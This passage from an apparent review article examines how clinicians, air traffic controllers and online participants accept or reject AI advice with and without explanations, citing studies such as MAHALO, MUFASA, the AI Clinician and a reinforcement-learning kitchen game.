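The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel the benefit of the AI. Let x be the share of predictions that resemble the biased ones. Without explanations, the gain and the loss balance when 2.9(1 − x) = 11.3x, which gives x = 20%. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives 33%. If these estimates are right, heatmaps made the AI somewhat safer to use, but a hospital would still be better off without the AI if more than a third of its predictions were biased. Both percentages are uncertain because they are calculated from uncertain effect estimates.

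The Hospitalist reports that the damage came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. It also quotes Jabbour as saying that the researchers meant the explanations to be obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was relying on the wrong areas. Clinicians with more training in reading heatmaps might have done better, and an online survey lacks the pressures and resources of a ward. Still, it is hard to think of an easier test of such explanations than a pneumonia diagnosis based on an area where pneumonia cannot appear.

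Research on treatment decisions has found similar results. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) paired descriptions of psychiatric patients with recommended antidepressants, some of which a panel of five specialists had scored as poor choices. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) summarise that study as finding that explanations did not protect clinicians from the poor recommendations. They also cite a study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% of whom correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin condition.

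### Sepsis doses with no known right answer

The researchers in the diagnosis experiment knew which answers were correct, but for many treatment decisions nobody knows the correct answer. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often makes blood pressure fall, and doctors respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Specialists disagree about how much of each to give and when.

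The AI Clinician is a program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors, based on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements and, for each group, picks the combination of doses with the best estimated survival out of 25 options. These estimates come from past treatment, so the kind of confounding that produced the asthma rule could in principle affect them too.

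Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors, with a median of 11 years' experience, to set both doses for patients on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 patients, some with no advice, some with a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, some with the AI Clinician's doses, and some with those doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the doses.

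Compared with no advice, doctors changed their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour when they saw the AI's dose and 85 when they also saw an explanation. The chart of other doctors' doses changed prescriptions by 70, which was not statistically significant. For vasopressors, the change was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute both with and without the explanation. So AI advice influenced the doctors, but explaining it had no detectable added effect. These figures count changes in either direction, and the right doses are unknown, so they don't show whether the influence was good for patients.

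The doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition, so the explanation did not noticeably slow them down. They may have barely looked at it. They rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict whether they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues add that the advice alone may have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion.

Another likely reason is that the explanation showed only why the program had put the patient in a particular group, not why patients in that group should receive more vasopressor. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of the group. Several participants commented that these measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this is a difficulty for any system whose strength lies in patterns that doctors can't see.

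### Accepting half of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician and chose patients for whom its recommendations differed from common practice. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients each. They saw the first patient without AI. For the other three, they saw the recommendation as plain text, then with a chart of the measurements that had placed the patient in a group, and finally with a chart comparing five possible treatments and showing how often other clinicians had chosen each.

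The explanations affected clinicians' ratings of the AI more than their treatment choices. On seven-point scales, the chart of measurements raised ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points and of its effect on their confidence by 1.08, compared with plain text. But clinicians chose exactly the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw. They had chosen the same treatment in 33% of cases without seeing any recommendation. Each percentage is based on 24 decisions, too few to detect a moderate effect. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so practice may have affected the results.

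In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision, two accepted at least part of its advice every time, and three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The largest group, of twelve, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the vasopressor but not the amount of fluid, or give fluid first and plan to add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if blood pressure did not recover.

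Negotiation doesn't fit a model of disagreement in which the operator either accepts or rejects the advice and one side is right. It can also produce treatments that nobody has evaluated. The AI Clinician estimates survival for a combination of doses as part of a whole course of treatment, so the estimate doesn't apply if a clinician gives half of the combination two hours later. Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians using the AI departed in 36 decisions from what most senior doctors chose unaided, but only 6 of those decisions fully matched the AI's advice. The other 30 were either in between or another choice altogether.

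Explanations sometimes led clinicians to favour conventional treatment. One abandoned a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing in the chart that very few others had done so. Another rejected the advice because they couldn't see why low blood urea was a reason to give fluids rather than vasopressors. Eight clinicians said they expected the AI to follow the treatment guidelines, which recommend fluids first. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one of them said. Yet Sivaraman and colleagues note some evidence that early vasopressors could help, so these clinicians may have rejected good advice because it was unfamiliar.

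The clinicians did catch one real fault. The program had divided past fluid doses into five levels with roughly equal numbers of cases. Since most four-hour periods in the records involved little fluid, the levels were very low, and the program once recommended 75 ml over four hours. A clinician compared that to "sprinkling water on her". The clinicians could see the problem without an explanation because the dose was outside anything they would prescribe.

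Newer studies have not changed these conclusions much. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) tested doctors in a physical simulation of an intensive-care unit, where the AI's dosing advice was sometimes unsafe. The doctors changed their prescriptions after seeing the advice in 46% of trials (105 of 228). Those whose own first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used 40 patients' records to compare no AI, AI doses alone and AI doses with explanations, with an expert panel's doses as the standard. It reports a slight improvement that was not statistically significant, but with eight clinicians, only a large effect would have reached significance.

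### Why developers saw what clinicians missed

The developers saw a statement about all patients, "Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia," which a doctor would immediately recognize as contradicting medical knowledge. A clinician with one asthmatic patient would see only a predicted risk. Suppose asthma should add 0.3 points to a patient's score but the model subtracts 0.3. A patient with a 10% risk before the asthma term would then appear to have a risk of 7.6% instead of 13%. Both numbers look plausible, so the clinician couldn't tell that 7.6% was wrong without an independent estimate.

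A clinician who read far enough down the list of a patient's points would see the negative asthma term. A heatmap gives the clinician much less information. To spot the biased pneumonia model, the clinician had to notice that the marked area lay outside the lungs, work out that the model might be responding to age, and then discount a prediction that could still have been correct, since old people do get pneumonia. Seeing the same misplaced marks on fifty X-rays would make the pattern obvious, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw only three biased cases.

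The two groups also had different jobs. The pneumonia researchers were deciding whether a model was safe, and could spend as long as they liked on a suspicious rule. The clinicians were deciding what was wrong with a patient or how to treat one, and checking the model was extra work. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians rated cases as harder when they saw the fullest explanation than when they had no AI. Unlike the researchers, the clinicians had access to the patient. Eleven of the 24 said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds to extra fluid. Such a check can expose bad advice whether or not the AI gives an explanation.

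This comparison is not controlled. The asthma rule is a single case that became famous because someone noticed it. It also differs from the heatmap experiment in the model, the type of error, the type of explanation and who was looking. A fairer test would give the same biased model to developers and clinicians and count how many in each group found the fault.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that researchers should validate models carefully to identify biased behaviour before deployment. Developers need to correct a fault found then only once, whereas a clinician who recognises it in use can override only one prediction at a time. But developers can miss faults even in readable models. Researchers on the 1990s project noticed the asthma rule but missed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues found in the same records two decades later.

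## Air traffic control: advice that matches the controller or advice that explains itself

A controller who handles aircraft at cruising height must keep any two of them at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft at the same height are converging, the controller can turn either one to pass in front of or behind the other, or change its speed or height. Usually several of these solutions work. Researchers have built systems that detect such conflicts and recommend a solution, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees to the right. The controller can accept or reject the recommendation.

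The advice can therefore differ from the controller's own solution even though both are safe. The earlier formula for disagreements doesn't apply here, because it assumes that exactly one side is right. A controller who rejects safe advice for another safe solution endangers nobody, but gets no help from the system and may have more work than without it. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's page on the MAHALO project, points out that controllers with an automated adviser have to process its advice and compare it with their own strategy, on top of their usual work.

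Designers who want controllers to use such advice can make it match the controller's own choices more closely, or have the system explain whatever advice it rates best. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), describes an early attempt at matching called CORA, which offered controllers a ranked list of solutions drawn from strategies that most controllers use. In small trials, controllers generally liked it, but they spent a lot of time searching the list for a solution they preferred and sometimes doubted that a suggestion would work. Preferences also differed by place, with controllers in Lisbon tending to turn aircraft and those in Malmö tending to change their altitude. Westin concluded that advice would have to match the individual controller, not just controllers in general.

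### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An algorithm that reliably imitates one person is hard to build, so researchers in the MUFASA project simulated one. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenes. Each scene came in four versions, rotated and given new place names so that the controllers wouldn't recognise them. Three weeks later, the same controllers worked through the scenes again with what they believed was an automated adviser. The advice was actually a replay of the controller's own earlier solution in half of the cases, and a colleague's different but workable solution in the rest. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

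The controllers accepted 75.0% of the replays of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues' solutions. They responded to the replays in 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues' solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, conclude that conformance may be important for whether controllers accept automation. But the controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports 61 rejections out of 256 replays, or 23.8%, while Westin's thesis reports 64, or 25%, which matches the 75.0% acceptance rate. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised the replays.

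Controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, but they also rejected about 25% of their own, so the unfamiliarity of the advice accounts for only about 18 of those 43 percentage points. The instructions may account for some of the rest. The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and had encouraged them to find solutions they preferred.

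The amount of traffic mattered as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenes and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate it. This did no harm because all the advice in the experiment worked, but it could have led to over-reliance if some had been faulty. An acceptance rate can therefore rise because operators are checking advice less carefully.

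### Three possible reasons for the rejections

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested three explanations for the rejected replays. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next. They might be biased against advice from a machine, or against advice from anyone, or the display might not have shown clearly enough why the advice made sense. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees.

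To measure consistency, the researchers had each controller solve the same conflict by hand four times, with the repeats hidden among other scenes. The two aircraft approached at right angles and at equal speed, so neither was the obvious one to turn. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) reports that eight of the 14 controllers started with one aircraft in two runs and with the other in the remaining two. Yet every controller was consistent by at least one measure. Some, for instance, always sent the aircraft they chose behind the other, whichever one they chose. The controllers disagreed with each other on how to solve the conflict.

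A replay could therefore repeat the part of a solution that a controller doesn't care about and miss the part that they do. It would also take little inconsistency to produce many rejections. Suppose a controller has two ways of solving a conflict, uses the favourite with probability r, and accepts only advice that matches what they would do at that moment. The chance that a replay matches is then

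r² + (1 − r)²

which equals 75% when r is about 0.85. A controller who departed from the favourite about once in seven times would reject a quarter of the replays. The controllers at Shannon weren't this strict, since they accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, so inconsistency probably doesn't explain every rejection.

The test of bias against machines was inconclusive. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation, but the controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, which left almost no room for a difference. In questionnaires, they rated solutions slightly safer when told they came from a controller than when told the same solutions came from automation. Some also said they had accepted advice they did not agree with.

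The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. The plain one showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed. The fuller one showed the safe combinations of heading and speed, which also made it easier to see where the other aircraft was. The trainees said the fuller display helped them understand why the system suggested a solution, but they accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) reports that this difference, of only two decisions, was not significant. Westin and colleagues also note that neither display explained why the system chose one solution over another.

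Inconsistency has the most support of the three explanations, though the study did not show that it caused the rejections at Shannon. Operators will sometimes reject even advice that matches their own past choices, so the acceptance rate for counterintuitive advice needs to be compared with the rate for advice that should seem familiar.

### How MAHALO generated and explained its advice

MUFASA had varied conformance without offering explanations. MAHALO, which ended in 2022, varied both conformance and explanation. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden for *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, most with long experience. Each controller first solved six different conflicts by hand, six times each. Four to six weeks later, the controllers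 worked with an automated agent that handled routine traffic and gave advice on conflicts.

There were three kinds of advice:

- Group advice came from a neural network that the researchers had trained on the controllers' own solutions. The network received an image of the conflict and learned which aircraft controllers would turn, and by how much.
- Personal advice should have come from a similar network for each controller, but one person's solutions were too few to train it. The researchers instead looked for patterns in how each controller had solved the repeated conflicts and wrote the advice to fit.
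- Optimised advice ignored the controllers' habits. It came from a program that treats other aircraft as repelling forces and the destination as an attracting one. A learning algorithm adjusted the program's settings to keep aircraft apart with the smallest possible detour.

The advice came with one of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added a short text giving the reason for the solution, including the target distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. The explanations covered what the advice was meant to achieve, not how the models worked internally.

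Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and explanation in each of two conflicts. In conflict A the aircraft's paths crossed at 68 degrees, and in conflict B at 134. Controllers could accept the advice as given, nudge the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its height instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advice and turn the other aircraft. (Retail companies have studied what happens when staff may adjust advice in this way.)

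### Mixed results for personal advice

If conformance reliably helped, controllers should have agreed most with personal advice throughout. The table shows which advice they agreed with most and the distance the optimised advice aimed for.

| Site and conflict | Distance aimed for by optimised advice (nautical miles) | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Optimised, ahead of personal and group |
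| Italy, B | 7.7 | No overall favourite |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

In conflict A in Italy, controllers changed the resulting distance between the aircraft by an average of only 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised, and by 1.62 when it was personal. They also rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own way of solving the conflict, so the "personal" advice evidently did not match what they wanted. Westin and colleagues say personal advice was the least stable kind because it was based on only six solutions per conflict and most controllers had varied theirs.

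They nevertheless conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. That is a fair summary of the Swedish results but not of the Italian ones. CORDIS says more cautiously that the effect varied in direction.

Explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure. Controllers tended to respond less favourably to advice with more explanation, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In conflict B in Italy, the effect depended on the kind of advice. With fuller explanations, controllers there agreed more with the group advice and less with the personal and the optimised advice.

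### The split by preferred distance

An average effect of zero can result from opposite effects in different people. When solving conflicts by hand, some controllers had kept aircraft much further apart than others. For each conflict, Westin and colleagues therefore divided the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual distance was to the one the optimised advice aimed for.

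In conflict B in Italy, the optimised advice aimed for a distance of 7.7 nautical miles. Nine controllers usually chose a distance within 1.0 mile of that, and the other nine usually differed from it by more than 1.1 miles. When the advice came with the full explanation, the first nine changed the distance by a median of 0 miles and the other nine by a median of 2.57 miles. The first nine also accepted the advice more readily. With less explanation, the differences were in the same direction but were not significant. In conflict B in Sweden, the medians with the full explanation were 1.05 and 3.24 miles, and both groups reduced the distance, evidently because they found it too large.

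Westin and colleagues think that the explanation made an existing disagreement visible. If the screen shows only a line for the new heading, a controller who likes to keep aircraft 10 miles apart has to estimate how far apart they will pass and may well accept the advice. If a text gives the distance as 7.7 miles, the controller sees that this is less than usual and turns the aircraft a little further. A controller who usually leaves about 8 miles has no reason to change anything.

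Conflict A in Italy offers some further support for this account. Without an explanation, controllers whose habits were far from the optimised advice agreed with it more than the others did. With the full explanation they agreed with it less than the others, but this difference was not significant. In conflict B in Sweden, however, fuller explanations did not generally make controllers with distant habits less favourable to the advice.

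With seven measures, two conflicts, two sites and three levels of explanation, the researchers could make 84 comparisons between the halves. Eleven were significant, and about four would be expected by chance if the halves did not differ. The difference between 0 and 2.57 miles is among the clearest, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a gap that is significant only with the full explanation doesn't prove that the explanation widened it. Testing that directly would need more than nine controllers in each half.

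The explanation helped controllers sort the advice by how well it fitted their habits, but this isn't evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice. All of these distances were above the required minimum of 5 miles, and controllers differ on how to weigh the extra room for error of a larger distance against the longer detour it usually requires. Sorting advice by habit improves results only if the habits are a good guide to the best solution, which MAHALO couldn't establish because it had no agreed standard for the best solution. Even its two optimised models gave different answers for conflict B, where the Italian version aimed for 7.7 miles and the Swedish one for 10.5, because the researchers had given them different options for distance and timing.

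None of the advice in MAHALO was deliberately faulty. CORDIS describes a thought experiment in which a good explanation should lower acceptance of faulty advice. By that standard, the trend towards less acceptance in MAHALO was not in itself a failure.

Each controller faced the same two conflicts nine times, which may have hidden an effect of explanation. A controller who had read in one run that the optimised advice aimed for 7.7 miles could remember it in a later run that didn't show the explanation, which would make the explained and unexplained runs look more alike.

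### When controllers want an explanation

Two other European projects asked controllers and planners more directly what they thought of explanations. In ARTIMATION, 21 professional controllers and students resolved conflicts with three displays. A "black box" showed only the chosen solution, a heatmap also showed the range of possible solutions, and a "storytelling" version gave the reasons step by step. *Examining decision-making in air traffic control* concludes that explanations are "not always necessary" and may be useful in education and training.

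Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, add that the professionals in ARTIMATION were generally less optimistic that the visual explanations would improve performance. They write that controllers under time pressure usually want any workable solution and would rather not think about the reasons for it. They suggest that in such cases it would be enough to show the distance the advice aims for. That distance is also the one fact in MAHALO's explanations that seems to have changed what controllers did.

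TAPAS, a Spanish-led project, tested a system for planners who work a day ahead. These planners find sectors of airspace where more flights are due than controllers can handle, and delay some of those flights on the ground. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes how the system does this for the whole airspace at once, whereas planners usually deal with one sector at a time. A neural network chose the delays. Because nobody could follow its reasoning, the developers trained a decision tree to imitate its choices and used the tree to explain them afterwards. For each flight, the explanation gave arguments for the delay and arguments for an alternative.

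The planners found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access, and they thought the tool gave too much detail. They said they would never look up the algorithm's steps, though they thought these could help with training and with certifying the system. The tool lacked information they wanted about consequences, such as how many flights a solution would affect and what it would do to each sector. They accepted the unfamiliar method in principle, provided it treated all airlines and countries fairly. But its solutions could cover several sectors at once, so a planner who liked only part of one had to accept or reject all of it.

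The planners also said that a more automated version would need few explanations, because they would come to trust it by using it if it worked. They gave the example of CASA, a program that already assigns delays across Europe. It is a black box to them, but they trust it because it solves the problem. This is a reasonable basis for trust when a system makes many similar decisions and planners soon see the results. But a good record gives little protection against a fault that appears only in rare situations, as with KataGo's trouble with looped groups. The TAPAS evidence also consists of opinions planners gave during a three-day trial, and Valle and colleagues did not measure whether explanations led to better decisions.

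Drawing on both MAHALO and ARTIMATION, Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that advice with high conformance and little explanation brought the greatest benefits. They also call explanation critical for trust when the system and the controller disagree. The two recommendations are compatible, since advice that matches what the controller had in mind hardly needs explaining. But when the advice doesn't match, MAHALO's results suggest that explaining it may well harden the disagreement rather than win the controller over.

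### What conformance can and cannot achieve

Advice that always matches the controller's own choice can save time and effort but can't improve the solution. In MUFASA, it saved about one second per decision. A system that imitates an individual controller can also copy that person's weaknesses, so Cocchioni and colleagues recommend checking personalised systems against independent performance targets.

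Westin warns that a system that matches controllers' own decisions can gain their acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. A controller who has seen a system agree with them a hundred times has learned that it can imitate them, but very little about how good its advice is when it differs from their own, which is when they most need to know.

This matters for Westin and colleagues' proposal for introducing new systems. Controllers may refuse to use a system until they trust it, but they can't learn to trust it without using it. The researchers propose starting with advice that closely matches each controller's style, then gradually moving towards better solutions as trust grows. The system would eventually train controllers, somewhat like the chess program whose unfamiliar ideas grandmasters learned from worked examples. If nobody tells controllers about the change, they will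 carry over trust that they formed while the advice was only copying them. Announcing each step and explaining the new kind of advice would make this less likely, though the researchers have not tested the gradual shift, announced or unannounced.

Personal models may become easier to build. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which twelve novices each trained a network on their own solutions. These personal networks predicted each novice's choices better than a network trained on everyone's solutions. They were most accurate for novices whose solutions were consistent.

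More recent research seeks a standard that doesn't depend on one controller's habits. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes assessing AI agents on the regulator-certified, simulator-based course that trainee controllers must pass, with expert instructors helping to judge them. Instructors can grade a solution on whether it is safe and orderly rather than whether it looks familiar. They may still mark down a good solution because it looks odd, but they can watch a whole exercise before deciding, while a controller at work has about 15 seconds to respond as two aircraft converge.

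## A virtual kitchen: correct advice that seemed wrong

The MAHALO researchers had no agreed standard for the best way to separate two aircraft, so they couldn't tell whether a controller who rejected advice was making a mistake. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) used a computer game whose best possible result could be calculated. The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

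### The game

The player manages a kitchen that has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, then cooking, then plating. The player assigns these tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), gives the number of steps each worker needs:

| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
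|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players learn how fast a worker does a task only by assigning it. The hard choices come when a worker is free but the only available task is one they do slowly. The player can assign it anyway or leave the worker idle until a more suitable task comes up. With all three workers, the best possible time is 20 steps, and the server should never cook.

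In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full staff and then four rounds without the chef. The best possible time was now 34 steps, and players could achieve it only by having the server cook two of the four burgers, although they had just learned not to let the server cook at all.

### How the algorithm chose a tip

Bastani and colleagues wanted to give players a single short rule, or tip, because people in pilot studies couldn't apply combinations of rules. A tip has the form "if condition ψ holds, take action a". Their algorithm chose the tip using recordings of earlier players who had received no tips.

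Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly from then on. Each time step costs one point, so a higher Q* means an earlier finish. For a tip ρ, let a ⊕ ρ be the action the player would take with the tip, which is the tip's action if its condition holds and the player's own action otherwise. The algorithm tries every candidate tip and picks the one that maximises

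(1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ Q*(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ ⊕ ρ)

where i runs over the k recorded games and t over the time steps in each. A tip scores well if it corrects mistakes that are both common and costly. For the kitchen without a chef, the algorithm chose "Server should cook twice".

The method assumes that a tip changes what players do without much changing the situations they later face. On that basis, the algorithm predicted that the tip would save 2.32 steps. This prediction was optimistic because it assumed that everyone would follow the tip and was based on only the slowest quarter of the recorded players.

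### A wrong tip that felt right

Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the 1,011 players to four groups. One group received no tip and another received the algorithm's. A third received "Server should cook once", the tip that earlier players had most often picked from a list as the most helpful. It was wrong, although it pointed in the right direction. The fourth group received a correct tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", from a simpler algorithm that looked for frequent differences between human and optimal play without considering how much each one hurt performance.

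| Tip | Average steps, first round without chef | Average steps, last round | Reached 34 steps in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.73 | 37.82 | under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.74 | 38.37 | under 1% |
| Server should cook once | 38.26 | 37.62 | under 1% |
| Server should cook twice | 38.19 | 37.14 | 19% |

Players given the algorithm's tip had the best average, but they saved only 0.68 steps compared with players given no tip, or about 18% of the distance to the optimum. The tip made a much more striking difference to how many players found the optimal plan. Bastani and colleagues write that players without a tip took four rounds to match the first-round result of those with the algorithm's tip. The averages in their earlier version suggest two rounds, since the group without a tip already averaged 38.21 steps in its second round without the chef.

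Players were more likely to follow the wrong tip, to have the server cook once, than the correct tip, to have the server cook twice. Aversion to algorithms can't explain this, because nobody told the players where the tips came from. Comments after the game suggest that cooking once fitted their intuition better. But players who got no tip had the server cook once at a similar rate, so many of those who seemed to follow the wrong tip would have done the same without it. Compliance with the correct tip started low and more than doubled over the four rounds.

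The correct tip also helped players discover parts of the optimal plan that it didn't mention, such as having the server chop once. Players who were told that the sous-chef should plate twice didn't discover any other parts of the plan, and they finished more slowly than players with no tip. Bastani and colleagues think these players struggled to fit the instruction into the rest of their plan because it concerned plating, which comes late in the game, while the main bottleneck was cooking. Correct advice can make results worse if the person doesn't know what else has to change.

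### The trade-off between quality and compliance

Bastani and colleagues conclude that when the best strategy is counterintuitive, there is an "intrinsic trade-off" between how good a tip is and how readily people follow it. A rough model shows what is at stake. If a share c of players change their play because of a tip, and each of them saves g steps on average, then

average saving = c × g

Suppose 80% of players follow an intuitive tip that saves half a step, while 30% follow an odd one that saves three steps. Averaged over all players, the intuitive tip saves 0.4 steps and the odd one 0.9, so the designer should choose the odd one. Replacing it with a more acceptable tip improves the average only if the share of players who follow the tip rises by a larger factor than the number of steps it saves each of them falls.

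"Intrinsic" is a strong word for a pattern seen in one game with a few tips. Players also seldom followed the tip about plating, and that tip helped nobody, so low compliance does not show that advice is good.

The model also treats c and g as independent, but a follow-up experiment with 1,496 people suggests they may not be. Everyone received the correct tip, and some groups also had an incentive to follow it in the first two rounds without the chef. Paying players to comply raised compliance in the final round by 18% but saved only 0.4 steps. Telling them that high-performing players had complied raised compliance by 8% but had no significant effect on speed. Doing both raised compliance by 13% and saved 0.01 steps. Players who comply for money or to fit in may never work out the rest of the plan, which would lower g as c rises.

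Another group received a "curriculum" that led them gradually towards the tip, but it did not meaningfully raise compliance by the end. This counts slightly against the proposal to introduce air traffic controllers to unfamiliar advice in stages, although two rounds of a game are a very short introduction.

### Results without reasons

The tip "Server should cook twice" is easy to understand, but the players received no reason for it. One wrote that it had seemed counterintuitive because the server was slow, but that after running into trouble they "tried it and came out ahead". Another tried it in two rounds, did badly both times and gave up on it. In the earlier version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues conclude that people have to believe a suggested action will help, as well as understand it.

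The experiment therefore tested whether results can persuade people to accept correct advice. No group received reasons, so the experiment can't show whether reasons would have persuaded people sooner. One short reason would have been that the sous-chef needs 32 steps just to cook all four burgers. That would have justified letting the server cook, but not having the server cook two burgers rather than one. If the server cooks one, the sous-chef spends 24 steps cooking the other three, and if the server cooks two, the server also spends 24 steps cooking. Having the server cook two leaves the sous-chef more time for other tasks, but that advantage is harder to see.

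### Outcome feedback compared with explanations

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (earlier titled *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) directly compared the effects of showing people outcomes and explaining the AI's predictions. In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw the prediction of an AI model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their estimate. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most, either to the model in general or to that prediction. Some learned after each couple whether the second date had happened.

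Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's prediction)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and settles on 60% gives the AI's prediction a weight of 0.5. Outcome feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of these four effects was statistically significant. The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. Feedback clearly improved accuracy in one experiment but not in the other.

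One reason for the modest gain is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went beyond the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved in the opposite direction rose from 3% to 7%. Going slightly too far did little harm, since errors generally kept shrinking until people had moved about twice as far as the AI suggested. Moving away from the advice did more harm. When people followed the AI and did worse than their own first estimate, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their errors grew. The model was right 79% of the time, so a single failure was a poor reason to rely on it less.

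In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked 609 people to run a virtual bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. For 30 rounds, most of them received recommendations from an algorithm that would have earned them about 10% more if they had always followed it. Some saw an explanation of why the algorithm recommended an order, how it calculated the order, or both. Others saw the algorithm's cumulative earnings next to their own, a comparison that is less sensitive to a single bad result than one day's earnings.

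| Information shown with the advice | Advice followed | Trust afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None about this algorithm | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Cumulative earnings | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Cumulative earnings clearly raised trust but had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice. Altintas and colleagues recruited this group four months after the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised. In this experiment, an accurate explanation encouraged under-reliance. Explaining both why and how made people follow the advice significantly less often, and explaining only how had a similar but weaker effect. Altintas and colleagues think that people who could see how the calculation worked wrongly believed they could improve on it. Only 8.5% of participants earned more than the algorithm would have.

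### Machines that make human mistakes

Players' reluctance to let the server cook twice resembles controllers' greater acceptance of advice that matched their own solutions. Both findings could tempt a designer to build systems that think like people. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested one version of this idea with 901 participants. They first measured which cases people tended to get wrong when judging someone's age from a photograph, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet again. They then built equally accurate advisers, some of which made mistakes where people were usually wrong and others only where people were usually right.

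Participants rated the humanlike advisers as more useful, accurate and predictable. When an adviser contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if its mistakes were humanlike and 26% if they were the opposite. But the humanlike advisers contradicted them in only 26% of cases, compared with 57% for the unlike ones. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all decisions in which the participant switched:

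- humanlike: 0.26 × 0.43 = 11%
- unlike: 0.57 × 0.26 = 15%

The machines whose advice people resisted more therefore had more influence overall, because they disagreed more often. They also raised accuracy slightly more.

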